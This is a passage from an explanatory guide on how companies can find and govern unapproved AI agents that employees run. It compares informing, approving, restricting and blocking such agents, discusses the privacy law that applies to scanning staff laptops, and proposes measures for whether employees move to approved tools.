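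Canale and Soulis chose the model's values to illustrate their argument, and they know of no study that has measured σ, the rate at which agentic artefacts create others. Real growth would also face limits, such as the supply of useful tasks. The equation treats every artefact alike, although a script that renames files matters much less than one that holds a production key. A team should therefore use the model to see which rates matter, and rank the artefacts it finds by the harm each could do.

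### Choosing a response

Once the team knows what the agent does, which data it reads and whose credentials it uses, the team has five main options, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | For the developer's home-made agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the user | The risk is low and the user may not know the rule | Explain the rule and name the approved harness |
| Approve the tool | It meets a real need, and enforced controls can limit it | Move it to a sandbox, give it its own credential and record an owner |
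| Move the user to an equivalent | An approved tool can do the same job | Set up the approved harness with the connector the developer was missing |
| Restrict access at the target system | The agent can reach something it shouldn't | Reduce the developer's standing access to the repository |
| Block | Harm is under way, or no available control makes the risk acceptable | Stop the script and replace any key it could read |

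Unlike the other responses, restricting access at the target system also limits agents that nobody has found. But a home-made agent often uses the employee's own credential, so any limit on the agent also applies to the employee. OpenAI recommends that sensitive actions require a new grant or stronger approval. For example, if merging code requires a second person's approval, the rule limits the developer and the hidden agent equally.

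According to Bello and Hastings, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device in 2026 to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the company network doesn't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection, but tighter access can still help by limiting which records an employee can open and upload.

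Blocking works best against known products. Microsoft (2026) offers device policies that stop the common ways OpenClaw runs, though these were at first limited to managed Windows devices. Home-made scripts cannot be blocked in a similar way, because blocking Python would also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

### Informing compared with blocking

Agent Detector notifies employees about unapproved agents but never blocks anything. When it finds one, it opens a window that lists the AI tools on the laptop, marks which are approved and links to the company's policy. The employee has to tick a box and accept, and Agent Detector records which version of the text they accepted. The window returns after every scan until the agent is gone.

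Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. Most people who use unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know the policy. Blocking tends to push them towards devices the company can't monitor. Companies also already own products that can block a program or a website, so a detector can pass its evidence to those products.

The paper tests how well the tool detects agents, but not whether the notice changes anyone's behaviour. An hourly window could easily become another prompt that people accept without reading, a risk the paper acknowledges. A single message from a person, followed by an offer of help, may work better.

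The modelling result most often quoted against blocking comes from Bello and Hastings, who conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. Their model measures the share of AI governance rules that a company can't enforce on personal accounts. It starts from a gap of 0.77 and reduces it according to how many of seven kinds of technical control the company uses:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × controls in use ÷ 7)

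The model's "prohibition" level is a written ban with no technical controls, so it enters the formula as 0 and the gap stays at its baseline of 0.77. With all seven controls, the gap falls to about 0.08. The result therefore follows from how prohibition is defined, and the parameters are assumptions rather than observations. It illustrates why a ban on paper may achieve little, but it doesn't test enforced blocking. Two of the seven controls, web gateways and cloud access brokers, can block AI services, and both reduce the gap in the model.

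Evidence from practice is also thin. Most of the Australian operators preferred monitoring to blocking, and several chose something in between. One showed a warning screen about sensitive data, some turned off only a product's riskier features, such as agent functions, and others waited until staff had an approved tool before blocking public ones. All the operators blocked DeepSeek, following government advice. These are managers' accounts of their own policies, so they can't show which approach reduced unapproved use the most.

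The team should usually inform the user, provide a working alternative, and then block the unapproved tool on an announced date. If an agent holds production keys or is sending customer data to an unknown party, the team should stop it first and explain afterwards, because notifying the user does not stop data from leaving.

### Employee privacy and notice

Checking every laptop every hour is a form of workplace monitoring, even if the tool collects very little. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of documents, and it records that a model key exists without recording the key. But each finding includes a user and a time, so several weeks of hourly findings show when a particular person works with an agent.

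The law varies by country, and Canale and Soulis discuss the European Union and France. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a private employer would usually rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. It must collect only what it needs and tell employees about the collection. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must also assess its effect on them beforehand. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that such a scan requires an assessment. French law requires employers to tell staff about such a tool before it collects information on them, and employers with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing it.

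Clicking "accept" on the notice does not count as consent, because an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely. The click records only that someone using the employee's account received the information. Canale and Soulis also removed from their standard notice a sentence that made users responsible for everything an agent does on their computer, because the sentence might misstate the law in some countries. A company's lawyers and data protection officer should check the wording of its own notice.

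By contrast, Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for its own discovery feature, which says that the scans run silently, without notifying users. A company that uses such a feature must still meet its legal duties to inform staff. A pilot without pop-up windows is a good way to find false alarms, provided the company first tells employees about the scanning. The company's rules on who may read harness records, and why, should also cover the scan findings.

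### Measuring whether the approved route works

The number of unapproved agents found is a poor measure by itself. It can fall because people have moved to the approved harness, because they have moved to their phones, or because the catalogue is out of date. A few other measures help to tell these apart:

- The time from an employee's request for a tool to their first working session with it. The team should report the slowest tenth of requests as well as the median, since the people who wait longest have the most reason to go elsewhere.
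- The time to decide on a narrow exception, such as access to one local database.
- The share of people moved to an approved tool who still use it a month later and have stopped using the old one.
- The share of agent use that is logged.

The share of agents that are logged will look too high if scans miss unlogged agents. Suppose the team counts each combination of user, device and agent type once, as Microsoft does, and finds 400 agents in use. If 300 of them send records to the SIEM, the measured share is 300 ÷ 400 = 75%. But if scans miss one unlogged agent for every one they find, there are 200 unlogged agents, and the true share is 300 ÷ 500 = 60%.

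The team can estimate how many agents its scans miss by running harmless test agents on a few laptops, at different times and for varying periods, and counting how many the scans find. It should repeat the test when the catalogue or the operating system changes, and publish the result next to the logged share. If the company starts with a small group, as Clinton recommends, it can take the first measurements there. If approval times fall and the logged share rises while the scans still find the same share of test agents, staff are probably moving to the approved route.
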